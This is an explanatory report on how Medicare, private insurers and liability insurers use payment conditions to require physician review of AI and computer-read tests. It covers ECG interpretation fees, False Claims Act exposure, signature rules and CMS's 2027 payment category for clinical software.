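# Payment rules and human oversight of AI: reimbursement, government contracts and liability insurance

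## How a condition of payment can require a person

A condition of payment is a requirement a provider must meet before a payer owes money for a service. Health insurers, government agencies and other large buyers attach such conditions to most of what they pay for. Many of these conditions require a person, such as a physician to read the test or an employee to work the hours on the invoice. As artificial intelligence takes on more of this work, these conditions can keep a person involved even where no law prohibits the software from acting alone.

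The electrocardiogram (ECG, or EKG in most American billing documents), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is an old and simple case. Computers have interpreted ECGs for decades by measuring the intervals, comparing the pattern with stored criteria and printing a suggested diagnosis. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, accepted computer reading as "a valid and effective technique" on a June 1985 page of its *Coverage Issues Appendix* (1984). Its successor, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), still pays for computer analysis as part of an ECG service. But CMS's *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), the current national rule, covers "review and interpretation of EKGs only by a physician". A clinic may run the software on every patient,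 but Medicare owes the interpretation fee, the part of a test's price that pays for a physician's reading and report, only if a physician reads the tracing too. The fee is small, a national average of $8.35 in 2026 according to AliveCor's *Kardia 12L Reimbursement Guide 2026* (2026).

That rule does not make it an offense to leave the reading of a tracing to the computer. Other law might, because a state can reserve diagnosis to licensed physicians, and a regulator may have allowed the software onto the market on terms that call for a physician's review. Such direct regulation permits or forbids an activity regardless of who pays for it. A payment rule has a narrower reach. HCFA's old rulebook, the *Coverage Issues Manual*, set out which services "can be paid for under Medicare", according to its foreword, and a service outside the list may still be legal. Noridian, a private company that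 processes Medicare claims, reminds providers in its audit report *Electrocardiogram, tracing only, CPT® 93005* that patients may pay privately for services that Medicare denies as outside its benefits. The clinic gets into trouble when it bills Medicare for a physician's reading but no physician read the tracing.

Legal permission to sell a product does not guarantee payment. Hundreds of radiology algorithms have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but Hall (2026) points out in *The Reading Room Podcast* that only a small number have a Category I CPT code, which is the American Medical Association's permanent type of numeric label for medical services. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also reminds its members that the Social Security Act bars Medicare from paying for services that are "not reasonable and necessary", and that software which automates a measurement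 already included in the radiologist's fee earns no separate payment.

### Assistive and autonomous AI

Assistive AI is software whose output a qualified person must review before anyone acts on it. People may act on the output of autonomous AI without anyone having reviewed that case. The difference is the permitted use, and a maker could in principle sell the same model either way. DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool marks suspected abnormalities to aid detection (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Aidoc's First Read drafts the text of the report and leaves final approval to the radiologist. The FDA has given it "breakthrough" status, which is not yet permission to sell it (AuntMinnie, *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*). IDx-DR, by contrast, screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease with no physician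 reading the image.

The FDA regulates all of these as medical devices. Most assistive tools take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with no predecessor, as IDx-DR once was, can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the risks afresh. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) says this can take more than a year. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a stricter requirement for autonomous tools, whose makers must show that the software will refuse any image outside its competence. IDx-DR may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist if the photograph is poor. Mousa's division of assistive and autonomous tools into two regulatory lanes is a simplification, because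 the formal routes sort devices by novelty and risk. A later autonomous product can therefore cite an earlier one as its predecessor and use the 510(k) route.

None of this binds a payer, so an insurer can decline to pay for an autonomous tool or pay only when a physician repeats the work.

### From the rule to the repayment

CMS first writes the rule. The ECG rule is a national coverage determination, and CMS explained in the notice issuing it that such determinations bind the contractors that pay claims and the administrative law judges who hear appeals. Those judges may not review the determination itself. Where CMS has made no national decision about a device, its regional contractors decide.

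A technician then attaches the electrodes, the software prints its reading, and a physician examines the tracing, writes a report and signs it. The signature is a sign-off, a person's recorded approval of the work. Nobody from Medicare is in the room, so CMS relies on the record and is particular about its contents. Its claims manual distinguishes an "interpretation and report" of an emergency patient's ECG, which earns its own fee, from a "review", which the fee for the emergency visit already covers. A note reading "EKG-normal" counts as a review. A payable report should address the findings, the relevant clinical issues and any earlier results available for comparison. Priority Health, a private insurer, has adapted the distinction to software. Under its *ECG interpretation* policy, the physician should record whether he or she agrees with the computer's findings, which ones are wrong,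 and any correction.

The billing office then sends Medicare a claim with the code for the service and the identity of the physician. The report itself normally stays in the clinic's files. CMS instructs a contractor that receives only one claim for a reading to presume that it was a genuine service to the patient, and to pay if the claim passes the usual tests. Medicare therefore pays without having checked that a person looked at the image. In one example in the manual, an emergency physician bills for reading a chest X-ray, and payment is appropriate as long as the contractor has no reason to think that a complete written interpretation is missing.

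The contractor checks a fraction of claims later by asking for the records. Noridian's *Echocardiogram (ECG) Documentation Requirements* lists, for example, the credentials of everyone who provided the service, a signature log or attestation where a signature is missing or illegible, and, for electronic records, an account of how the system creates a signature. Private insurers have similar powers. UnitedHealthcare's *Electrocardiographic Services (NCD 20.15)* (2013), a policy built on the Medicare rule, provided for review before payment and data analysis afterwards. Such an audit can establish that a physician signed, but it is much weaker evidence that the physician studied the tracing, because a careful reading can leave the same record as a nominal sign-off, one given with little or no examination of the work.

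If the record falls short, the contractor denies the claim or takes the money back. For an honest mistake the matter usually ends there.

### The False Claims Act

The federal False Claims Act, which Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) dates to 1863, applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly keeps money owed to the government. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a clinic owner cannot avoid liability by deliberately not asking who reads the tracings.

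The plainest false claim is a bill for something that never happened, such as a physician's reading of an ECG that only a computer read. A claim can also be false when the provider performed the service but concealed that it had broken a condition attached to it. The Supreme Court considered such a claim in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), after a teenager died following treatment at a Massachusetts clinic where unlicensed staff worked without proper supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, for their services. The Court held that billing for specific services while concealing such a breach can be fraud, but only if the breach is material, meaning that it would matter to the government's decision to pay. Calling a requirement a condition of payment does not settle whether it is material. If officials regularly pay in full although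 they know that providers ignore the requirement, that is strong evidence that it is not material, so a rule requiring a person can lose much of its force even if no one repeals it.

The size of the potential liability explains much of why providers comply. A defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $10,000 for each false claim. A thousand false bills for reading ECGs, at $8.35 each, would cost Medicare $8,350. The defendant would owe about $25,000 in tripled damages, but the penalties could add more than $10 million. Few defendants pay on that scale, since most cases settle and the government gives credit for disclosure and cooperation. Still, the per-claim penalty weighs most heavily on cheap services billed in large numbers, the same services for which a provider might be tempted to let the software work alone.

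A private person who knows of fraud against the government can file a *qui tam* suit on its behalf and typically keeps 15% to 30% of what the suit recovers. Writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Willett (2026) described the procedure in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The whistleblower files under seal, and the government has 60 days, or longer if the court allows, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may pursue the case alone. The government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the case over the whistleblower's objection, as it did in *Jackson*, a suit about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials.

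Whistleblower suits give a provider reason to comply even when no audit is due. The technician and the biller both know whether a physician ever opens the tracings, and either could profit from reporting one who doesn't. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the settlements and judgments. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the $6.8 billion total includes judgments still on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The threat of a suit works best against an omission that colleagues can see. It is less effective against a physician who signs two hundred printouts in a sitting without looking at them, since perhaps only the physician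 knows.

Whistleblower suits are under legal challenge. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected one constitutional objection to them and returned others to the trial court, and similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If the challengers won, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have to find on its own the kind of cases whistleblowers now bring, which accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the 2025 total.

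### Other payers

Medicare's conditions also appear in the rules of Medicaid plans and private insurers. The states run Medicaid with federal money and often hire private companies to manage it. One of these companies, Molina Healthcare, reproduces the Medicare text on interpretations and reviews in its *X-Rays and EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients*. Priority Health, a private insurer, cites the same passage of the CMS manual. Private insurers' rules bind a physician mainly through contract, so whether a rule applies depends on what the physician has agreed to, as the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) notes in its *X Ray EKG FAQ*. The False Claims Act does not cover a bill that involves no government money, so a private insurer has to rely on audits, its contract and ordinary fraud law.

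Government agencies also buy software, research, engineering and much else, and they write their conditions into contracts and grants. The False Claims Act applies to those payments as it does to Medicare's. Liability insurers pay when someone sues over a bad reading of a test, not for the reading itself. They can make a physician's review a term of the cover, or add an AI exclusion, a clause that removes cover for losses caused by AI. The effect on a hospital can be much the same as that of a payment condition, since a hospital without malpractice cover, Mousa argues, cannot afford to let algorithms sign reports.

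### What the rules were for

Most of these requirements predate modern AI and were meant chiefly to stop fraud or hold down cost. In its 1985 ECG instructions, for example, HCFA was concerned with the bill and had no complaint about the computer's accuracy. It said that because the software saved the physician so much time, the physician's charge "should be substantially less" than for an unaided reading, and the complete service should never cost more than it had before. If a laboratory's claim named no reviewing physician, the contractor was to assume that there was no physician's work to pay for and set the charge accordingly. Medicare's 1995 rule on emergency patients, which ACEP's *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations* reproduces, was similarly meant to avoid paying two doctors for reading one test. Radiologists, who stood to lose the fee, objected on grounds of quality, arguing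 that they were better qualified than emergency physicians to do the reading.

Concern for patients may well have played a part in reserving the interpretation fee to physicians. But a payer that keeps a person in the process mainly to control its spending has no strong reason to keep that person once software does the job for less. It therefore makes sense to ask whether such a rule really requires a person, whether that person checks anything, and whether the rule will last. The text of the ECG rule does require a physician, and that requirement has already lasted through three decades of computer reading. It is much harder to tell from a claim form whether the physician who signs has looked at the tracing.

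## Finding the physician requirement in a Medicare claim

Anyone can look up whether Medicare required a physician to read a test, although the claim gives an auditor little evidence of how carefully the physician read it. The requirement may come from a statute, a regulation, a coverage determination, a manual or a fact sheet. These sources differ in how firmly they bind a clinic and in who can change them. It is best to start with the statute and work down, because what sounds like a firm requirement in a manual sometimes has no basis in law.

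### The statute

Section 1861 of the Social Security Act, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Part E—Miscellaneous Provisions*, contains Medicare's definitions. It defines the "physicians' services" that Medicare covers as "professional services performed by physicians". A physician is a doctor of medicine or osteopathy whom the state has authorized to practice, although dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and chiropractors also count for narrower purposes. Even accurate software cannot meet this definition.

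The Act lists diagnostic tests separately from physicians' services and does not define them as the work of physicians. The price of a typical test is divided along similar lines, with a technical component that pays for running the test and a professional component that pays for interpreting it. Anyone looking for a physician requirement therefore needs to know which component the claim is for.

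A physician requirement sometimes allows for other clinicians. Medicare also covers work by physician assistants and nurse practitioners that would count as physicians' services if a physician did it, as long as state law allows them to do it. The physician assistant must work under a physician's supervision, and the nurse practitioner in collaboration with a physician. In either case, the clinician is still a person whom the state has authorized to do the work.

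The other phrase to look for is in section 1862, which bars Medicare from paying for anything that is not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury" (Social Security Administration, *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer*). CMS has used this phrase to require particular people, although it seems to concern the treatment and not the person giving it. Under CMS regulations, a test is not reasonable and necessary unless the required person is involved.

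### The regulations

Section 410.32 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the physician requirement for diagnostic tests. The text as of July 2026, published in the government's online edition (eCFR) as *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, requires an order from the physician who is treating the patient and who uses the result in managing the patient's problem. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and several other kinds of clinician may order tests under the same conditions if the work is within their legal authority.

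Medicare does not pay for a test that nobody with this authority ordered, because such a test does not count as reasonable and necessary. The regulation does not make the test illegal. A hospital could use software to scan records for patients who need an ECG, but Medicare would not pay for the ECGs unless a treating clinician ordered them.

CMS can relax a requirement like this without new legislation. During the COVID-19 emergency, it paid for one coronavirus test per patient without a clinician's order. It also lets audiologists give a patient one hearing test a year without an order, if the problem is not acute and the test does not concern balance disorders or hearing aids.

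The same regulation sets out who must supervise a test. It defines three levels:

- **General supervision:** the physician has overall direction and control but need not be present. The physician remains responsible for training the staff who run the test and for maintaining the equipment.
- **Direct supervision:** the physician must be in the office suite and immediately available throughout, though not in the room. For many services, presence by live video is enough.
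- **Personal supervision:** the physician must be in the room during the procedure.

General supervision is the minimum for most tests that Medicare pays for under its physician fee schedule, and CMS publishes the required level for each billing code in the schedule's data files. In many cases a nurse practitioner or another qualified clinician can supervise instead of a physician. A test without the required supervision is not reasonable and necessary.

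These levels apply only to the technical component of a test (Radiology Today, 2015). A physician who provides general supervision may be miles away and need not ever see the result. Even a physician who stands beside the machine is supervising only the running of the test. Reading the result is a separate service with its own conditions.

Some tests are exempt from the supervision rule, including most laboratory and pathology procedures. Diagnostic mammography is also exempt, and the regulation's text includes a note that the FDA regulates it. Direct regulation may require human oversight even where the payment rules do not, so the lack of a supervision requirement in those rules does not show that the law lets a machine work alone.

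The conditions for reading a hospital test are in a different part of the regulations, section 415.120. HCFA explained them in its rule for services from January 1996, which ACEP reproduces. The professional component includes an interpretation and a written report for the patient's hospital record. Radiologists had asked HCFA to pay only board-certified specialists for reading X-rays. HCFA replied that nothing in the Act would support such a restriction. When Congress wanted special qualifications for a service, as it did for mammography, it had written them into the statute. Any licensed physician could therefore claim the fee, even if specialists might do the job better.

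### Coverage determinations and manuals

A national coverage determination applies the statute to a particular service. Section 1862 requires CMS to notify the public and take comments before a determination takes effect, and to publish its reasons and its responses to the comments. A determination binds contractors and administrative law judges, as the ECG rule does. If there is no national determination, a regional contractor may have issued a local one.

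CMS collects the national determinations in a publication it calls a manual, though most of Medicare's manuals are instructions to contractors and have much less legal force. When CMS revised its signature instructions in *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), it described the change as "technical direction" under the contractors' existing contracts and added that it involved no legislative or regulatory policies.

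David Glaser, a lawyer who advises clinics and hospitals, argues in ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* that manuals do not bind providers and cannot require a signature unless a statute or regulation supports the requirement. He knew of none that made a signature on a medical record a condition of payment. Glaser was criticizing a November 2021 version of the manual, in which CMS wrote that the people responsible for a patient's care had to authenticate the services they provided or ordered.

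The 2024 version comes closer to Glaser's position. CMS now asks that the responsible people be "identifiable", and it tells contractors to look for a signature only if a statute, regulation or coverage determination requires one, or if they doubt that the record is authentic. Glaser's argument is still of limited help to a clinic, because contractors follow the manual when they decide whether to pay. A clinic that ignores the manual may be right about the law but still have to prove it on appeal, after it has already lost the money.

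The manual also states that "Conditions of participation (COP) are not conditions of payment." Conditions of participation are the standards that a hospital or other institution must meet to take part in Medicare. A rule that a physician must head a hospital department may be one of them. Breaking that rule can endanger the hospital's place in the program, but it does not by itself make the bill for a particular test improper.

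### What the signature guidance covers

In July 2025 CMS revised its fact sheet on signatures. CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025) announced the new information, which covers stamped signatures, AI, and the statements and logs that clinics can use to correct a defective signature. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, a physician or other practitioner must sign any medical record transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software.

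This extends an older rule about human scribes to software. In the previous edition of *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), CMS told clinicians to sign entries a scribe had prepared for them. The scribe did not have to sign, and the clinician did not have to record who the scribe was. That edition did not mention AI.

The guidance therefore concerns records. It allows a clinic to have software transcribe every consultation, as long as the clinician signs the notes. It does not settle whether software may diagnose a patient or read a test. A physician's signature on an AI-transcribed note does not turn a computer's reading of an ECG into a physician's reading, which the ECG coverage rule and the statute require. Ensora Health, which sells software to therapy practices, also points out that the fact sheet is guidance, not a regulation.

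CMS's new text on stamps allows a rubber stamp only if the signer has a physical disability and, in the wording that DecisionHealth's *Docs can use signature stamps if ‘disabled,’ and can prove it* (2025) quotes, "provides proof of their inability to sign". The 2024 manual already contained this exception and traced it to the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. By using the stamp, the signer certifies having reviewed the document.

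CMS accepts electronic signatures from anyone. The software must protect the record against modification, and the person whose name is on the signature and the provider are both responsible for the authenticity of the information. CMS sets no minimum time for reading a note before signing it electronically and no limit on how many notes a clinician may sign at once.

CMS defines a handwritten signature broadly, as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". When a scribe wrote the note, the treating clinician affirms more specifically by signing that it "adequately documents the care provided". The clinician thus vouches for the record as an account of what happened. If the record falsely describes a physician's examination of a tracing, the physician who signed it is answerable for the falsehood.

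### What happens to an unsigned record

A clinic may be able to remedy a missing signature before a contractor denies the claim. If the contractor requests a patient's records and finds an unsigned note where a statute, regulation or coverage determination requires a signature, it considers whether the rest of the record satisfies the requirement. If it doesn't, the contractor can invite the clinic to send an attestation, a signed and dated statement from the note's author confirming that the note is accurate. The clinic normally has 20 calendar days to send it. If the attestation resolves the problem, the reviewer can consider the note. Otherwise, the contractor may deny the claim.

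If a signature is illegible, the clinic can send a signature log, a list that matches clinicians' names with their handwriting. The clinic may create the log after the auditor asks.

If no rule requires a signature, the contractor decides whether it needs one to identify the author. If it does not need one, CMS instructs the contractor to disregard the missing signature and judge the claim on the rest of the record. If the record looks false, the contractor can refer the case to fraud investigators.

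An attestation has to come from the person who made the entry, so a colleague in the same practice cannot supply it. It also cannot be used to backdate anything. Where a rule requires a physician to sign a treatment plan before therapy begins, a later attestation can establish whose illegible signature is on the plan but cannot show that the physician approved an unsigned plan in time. CMS does not accept attestations for missing signatures on orders either. However, orders for clinical diagnostic tests do not need a signature, according to AAPC, an association of medical coders. The physician's notes still have to show that he or she wanted the test.

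Contractors may require more than the national manual does. CGS Medicare, one of Medicare's regional contractors, reported in *CERT Signature Errors on the Rise* (2025) that denials for missing, illegible or undated signatures had increased in Medicare's program for measuring payment errors. It told providers that every entry needed a legible signature with the author's credentials and the date. But under the manual, a reviewer can often work out the date of an undated note from the entries around it, and must not deny a claim because a signature log lacks credentials. A clinic avoids trouble by meeting the contractor's stricter standard, but one already in a dispute should cite the manual.

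### The ECG from statute to fee

The ECG shows how these rules combine. The fee for interpreting one has unusually strong statutory protection. Until 1993, Medicare's fees for visits and consultations included an allowance for reading an ECG. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 required Medicare to pay separately for interpreting an ECG performed or ordered in connection with a visit to a physician, and to take the cost of the reading out of the fee for the visit. The provision is section 1848(b)(3) of the Social Security Act (U.S. Code, 2010), and its wording was unchanged in April 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *Payment for Physicians' Services* (2026).

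To keep the change from raising total spending, Congress told Medicare to reduce the relative values of physicians' services across the board and to make an equivalent cut for anesthesia. Part of what physicians gained from the new ECG fee therefore came out of their payments for other work.

The 1993 law requires a separate payment for reading the tracing within a fee schedule for physicians' services, but the requirement that physicians perform those services comes from section 1861. CMS's national coverage rule is more explicit and covers interpretation "only by a physician". That wording is narrower than the statute, which generally allows Medicare to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants for work a physician would otherwise do. A clinic that wants one of them to read its ECGs should ask its contractor how the provisions fit together. None of the provisions allows Medicare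 to pay the interpretation fee for a computer's reading.

Under the current version of its ECG rule, in effect since August 2004, CMS covers computer analysis when the clinic provides it in the same setting and circumstances that CMS requires for other ECG services. The rule also describes the use of Holter monitors, portable recorders that patients typically wear for 24 hours. A computer analyzes the recording, and a physician then interprets the computer's report. CMS therefore expected some physicians to work from computer analysis long before current AI systems existed.

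Elsewhere, the same rule requires staff who are not physicians. Some patients go home after a heart attack with a device that sends ECG data by telephone. Medicare covers 24-hour attended monitoring of these signals only if a technician or other non-physician is at the receiving center to take them, and a tape recorder does not meet this requirement. The technician should also be able to reach a physician at any hour. When a portable X-ray company performs an emergency ECG, a physician must be present during the test or immediately afterward. Searching the rule only for the word "interpretation" would miss both the technician requirement and the requirement that a physician be present.

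For the ordinary reading, the physician has to produce a written report. During the debate over the 1996 rule, a contractor's medical director objected that nobody could tell from a claim whether an emergency physician had written one. HCFA answered that a physician who submitted a claim was stating that the report existed. A radiologist complained that nurses or medical students often made the first reading of an emergency X-ray and that no staff emergency physician ever looked at the film. HCFA thought this irrelevant because physicians would have to look at the film themselves before they could write a report on it, according to the text that ACEP reproduces.

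When a physician had to compose the report, it was reasonable to assume that a report meant the physician had viewed the image. Now that software can draft a report for the physician to sign, the report is no longer good evidence of this, although the physician is still required to view the image.

The ECG rule requires a physician's interpretation but does not mention a signature. Under the 2024 manual, a reviewer therefore need not deny a claim because the ECG report is unsigned, provided that no local coverage determination or other law requires a signature and the record shows which physician wrote the report. A claim is weaker if it rests on a signed machine printout with nothing to show that the physician interpreted it, because the signature identifies who is responsible but the interpretation Medicare pays for is still missing.

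### What Medicare pays for the reading

Medicare calculates the fee from relative value units (RVUs), its measure of the resources that a service takes. The statutory formula is:

Fee = total RVUs × conversion factor × geographic adjustment

The conversion factor turns the units into dollars. For most physicians it is $33.4009 in 2026. Without the geographic adjustment, it reproduces the national average fees that AliveCor lists:

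| Service | CPT code | Physician work RVUs | Total RVUs | 2026 fee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracing only | 93005 | 0.00 | 0.21 | $7.01 |
| Interpretation and report only | 93010 | 0.17 | 0.25 | $8.35 |
| Tracing, interpretation and report | 93000 | 0.17 | 0.46 | $15.36 |

The fee for the interpretation, for example, is 0.25 × $33.4009, or $8.35. These fees apply to services in 2026. The law requires CMS to set each year's fees before November 1 of the previous year, so a reader checking a later claim needs that year's schedule.

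The physician's part accounts for $8.35 of the $15.36. About $5.68 of that pays for 0.17 units of work, which the statute defines as physician time and intensity, and the remaining $2.67 covers practice expenses and malpractice costs. The tracing accounts for the other $7.01 and includes no physician work. If a clinic runs the test and the computer but no physician interprets the result, the clinic can bill only for the tracing.

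Congress requires a separate ECG fee but has not set its size. CMS must review relative values at least every five years and can change them to reflect changes in medical practice. If software made the reading much quicker, CMS could cut the work component without abolishing the physician requirement. It could also pay for a computer's reading as a diagnostic test, as it already does for some autonomous AI, without calling the software a physician.

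Newer billing codes separate the physician's reading from the tracing, as older codes do, even when software generates the tracing. AliveCor sells a device that records from a reduced set of electrodes and uses an algorithm to produce a 12-lead ECG. Temporary CPT codes for this service distinguish the tracing from the "interpretation and report". According to AliveCor's list for 2026, Medicare pays hospitals $60.59 for the outpatient tracing, while the physician codes have no national fee and regional contractors decide whether to pay. Medicare can thus start paying for new software before it reliably pays the physician who reads the output.

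These fees pay for a physician's reading whether or not it changes the computer's answer. The claim form has no place to record a correction, so Medicare's billing data cannot show how often physicians make one. An auditor could count corrections from patient records if the clinic keeps the computer's original reading alongside the physician's final report, or from notes like those Priority Health requests.

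### A checklist for any service

For another service, the same questions lead to the relevant documents. The answers here are for a routine ECG in a physician's office.

| Question | Where to look | Answer for a routine ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Who must order it? | 42 CFR 410.32(a) | The treating physician, or another clinician with authority to order tests |
| Who may bill for the reading? | Sections 1861 and 1848 of the Social Security Act, then any national or local coverage determination | A physician who interprets the tracing and writes a report, under national determination 20.15 |
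| Who must be present? | 42 CFR 410.32(b), the supervision level for the billing code, and the coverage determination | Nobody with a physician's license during the tracing if the level is general supervision |
| Who must sign? | The statute, regulation and coverage determination first, then section 3.3.2.4 of the Program Integrity Manual | The author of the report, if a local determination requires it or the reviewer cannot otherwise identify the author |

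## When Medicare pays for software that no physician checks

Medicare can pay for a test that only software has read, because the Social Security Act lists diagnostic tests separately from physicians' services. It does so for software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. This is unusual, since most of the AI Medicare pays for gives a measurement, a risk score or a warning to a physician, who still interprets the case.

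### The AMA's three classes of AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and owns the CPT codes, sorts AI services into three classes in Appendix S of its code book. It uses "assistive" more narrowly than most writers do, because it puts some software that a physician must review into a separate "augmentative" class.

| Class | What the software does | Must a physician interpret the result? | Physician's pay |
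|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects data that may matter, without analyzing it | Yes | The usual fee for the reading |
| Augmentative | Analyzes or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result | Yes | The usual fee for the reading; the analysis may have its own code |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | No | None for interpretation |

Assistive software often earns a hospital nothing extra. One exception is BriefCase-Triage, which flags urgent findings on CT scans. Medicare pays hospitals up to $137.53 more per case for it in fiscal 2027, according to ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. Augmentative software can earn much more if it produces something the physician would not otherwise have. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) lists a base payment of $950.50 for one such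 service, which measures plaque in the coronary arteries from a CT scan.

For 2027 the AMA has kept the three classes but changed how it defines them. The old definitions depended on the "work performed by the machine", as the law firm WSGR explains in *CMS Proposes Payment Frameworks for "Software as a Medical Service"* (2026). That wording fitted poorly with Medicare's fee formula, which counts only a physician's effort as "work". The new definitions depend on the software's output and its role in the clinical interpretation.

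Twenter (2026), in *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*, reports that ten of the new codes are for AI. A class or a code does not commit Medicare to paying for a service, because CMS and its contractors decide separately whether to cover each service and at what price.

### IDx-DR and CPT code 92229

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for it. Since no physician reads the photographs, the FDA's safeguards are largely limits on which patients and images the software may handle. Mousa writes that, besides the limits on the patient's age and history, the software needs two photographs of the back of the eye, centered on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision. Each must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the software must reject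 an image spoiled by glare, a small pupil or poor focus. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, agrees to cover a clinic's losses from some of the software's errors.

Someone at the clinic takes the photographs and, as with other diagnostic tests, a treating clinician has to order the screening and use the result. But Medicare does not require anyone to look at the photographs and confirm the software's reading.

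A clinic bills for the service under CPT code 92229. CMS had trouble pricing it because of how the physician fee schedule adds up a service's relative value:

Total RVUs = physician work + practice expense + malpractice insurance

Physician work accounts for 0.17 of the 0.25 units for reading an ECG but none of the units for 92229, so nearly all of the fee for 92229 has to come from practice expense, which covers staff time, equipment and supplies. CMS knows how to count the camera and operator that a clinic needs to use IDx-DR, but it had no accepted way to count what the clinic pays for the analysis itself.

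The RUC, an AMA committee that recommends relative values to CMS, proposed including a $25 fee for each use of the software. CMS refused in its final rule for 2021 and left its regional contractors to set their own prices. In the rule for 2022, it set a national value by a "crosswalk", borrowing the value of another code whose resources it considered comparable. It chose 92325, a code for modifying a contact lens, which involves no diagnosis and no AI.

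WSGR describes payment by this method as generally low. The practice expense calculation relies heavily on surveys of physicians' costs from the late 2000s, before clinics bought such software. A maker that removes the physician from a reading therefore also removes what is usually the largest part of the payment, however accurate the software is. The clinic saves the physician's time, and whether it gains overall depends on what that time costs.

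### Software as a Medical Service

In July 2026 CMS proposed a payment category for clinical software, Software as a Medical Service (SaMS), to begin in 2027. It would cover software that supports clinical decisions by analyzing patient data with an algorithm. CMS had called these products "Software as a Service", but the technology industry uses that term for any software sold over the internet. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that a hospital's billing system or electronic records would not qualify.

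Most of the proposal concerned hospital outpatient departments. Medicare sorts their services into groups called ambulatory payment classifications (APCs), each with its own payment rate. Services in a clinical APC are medically similar and use similar resources. Software is hard to place in one because much of its cost is a license fee rather than staff time or supplies.

CMS identified 36 billing codes as SaMS, including codes for automated analysis of retinal images, estimates of coronary blood flow from CT scans, heart-risk scores from ECGs and measurements of brain MRI scans. CMS proposed moving 21 of the 36 from clinical APCs to New Technology APCs, which are normally for procedures too new to have useful claims data. For example, ACR reports that code C8001, which it lists under 3D printing, would move from the lowest class of diagnostic tests to the third level of New Technology.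 The new rates would be close to those of 2026. CMS called the arrangement interim while it works on a permanent method.

Medicare does not necessarily pay separately for software on the list. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, reports that for some codes the payment for another service on the same claim may already include the software, and that CMS proposed to leave these codes unchanged. CMS also proposed no change for codes that Medicare does not pay separately. It had considered including more of the software in other payments but concluded that this could interrupt patients' access.

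The proposal also included a new status indicator, O1. Medicare contractors use these codes to determine whether and how to pay for an outpatient service. O1 would work like the existing indicator S, so a hospital that ran two analyses of the same scan would receive the full rate for both. CMS asked whether it should instead discount additional services on the same claim, as it does under indicator T. It was worried about software makers that charge hospitals for each use. Per-use fees may be a real cost to the hospital, but they can also encourage unnecessary analyses.

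Another part of the proposal would move ten codes for software analysis of existing laboratory data out of the laboratory fee schedule. Patients could then owe a copayment for analyses that had cost them nothing, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. The proposal for physicians' offices was much more limited. CMS adopted the new name, left regional contractors to price some of the software analyses, and asked for ideas about a consistent approach across settings.

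CMS issued its final outpatient rule on November 3, 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*), and announced the final physician fee schedule the next day. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that one of that month's payment rules recognized software as a medical service, though officials were still working out what some AI services are worth. That recognition does not settle how Medicare treats each of the 36 codes. A hospital should look up the code in Addendum B, the list of codes, status indicators and rates that CMS publishes with the outpatient rule, because the July assignment may have changed.

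At least one service on the proposed list, the automated retinal analysis described by code 92229, needs no physician's interpretation. The SaMS label does not exempt the other services from interpretation. CMS defines the category as software that supports clinical decisions, and O1 governs only how the hospital gets paid. Whether a physician must interpret an ECG risk score or an estimate of coronary blood flow depends on the code's description, any coverage determination and the terms of the FDA's authorization.

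Many SaMS payments will come on top of a physician's fee. The outpatient rate pays the hospital for producing the analysis, and the physician bills separately for interpreting the scan. Bettelheim warns that Medicare could pay rates based on physicians' labor for services that now require much less of it. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that current payment models hold back valuable clinical AI and raise costs where providers adopt it. Paying separately for software removes one obstacle to its use, but CMS saves nothing unless it also reduces the physician's fee or stops requiring a physician.

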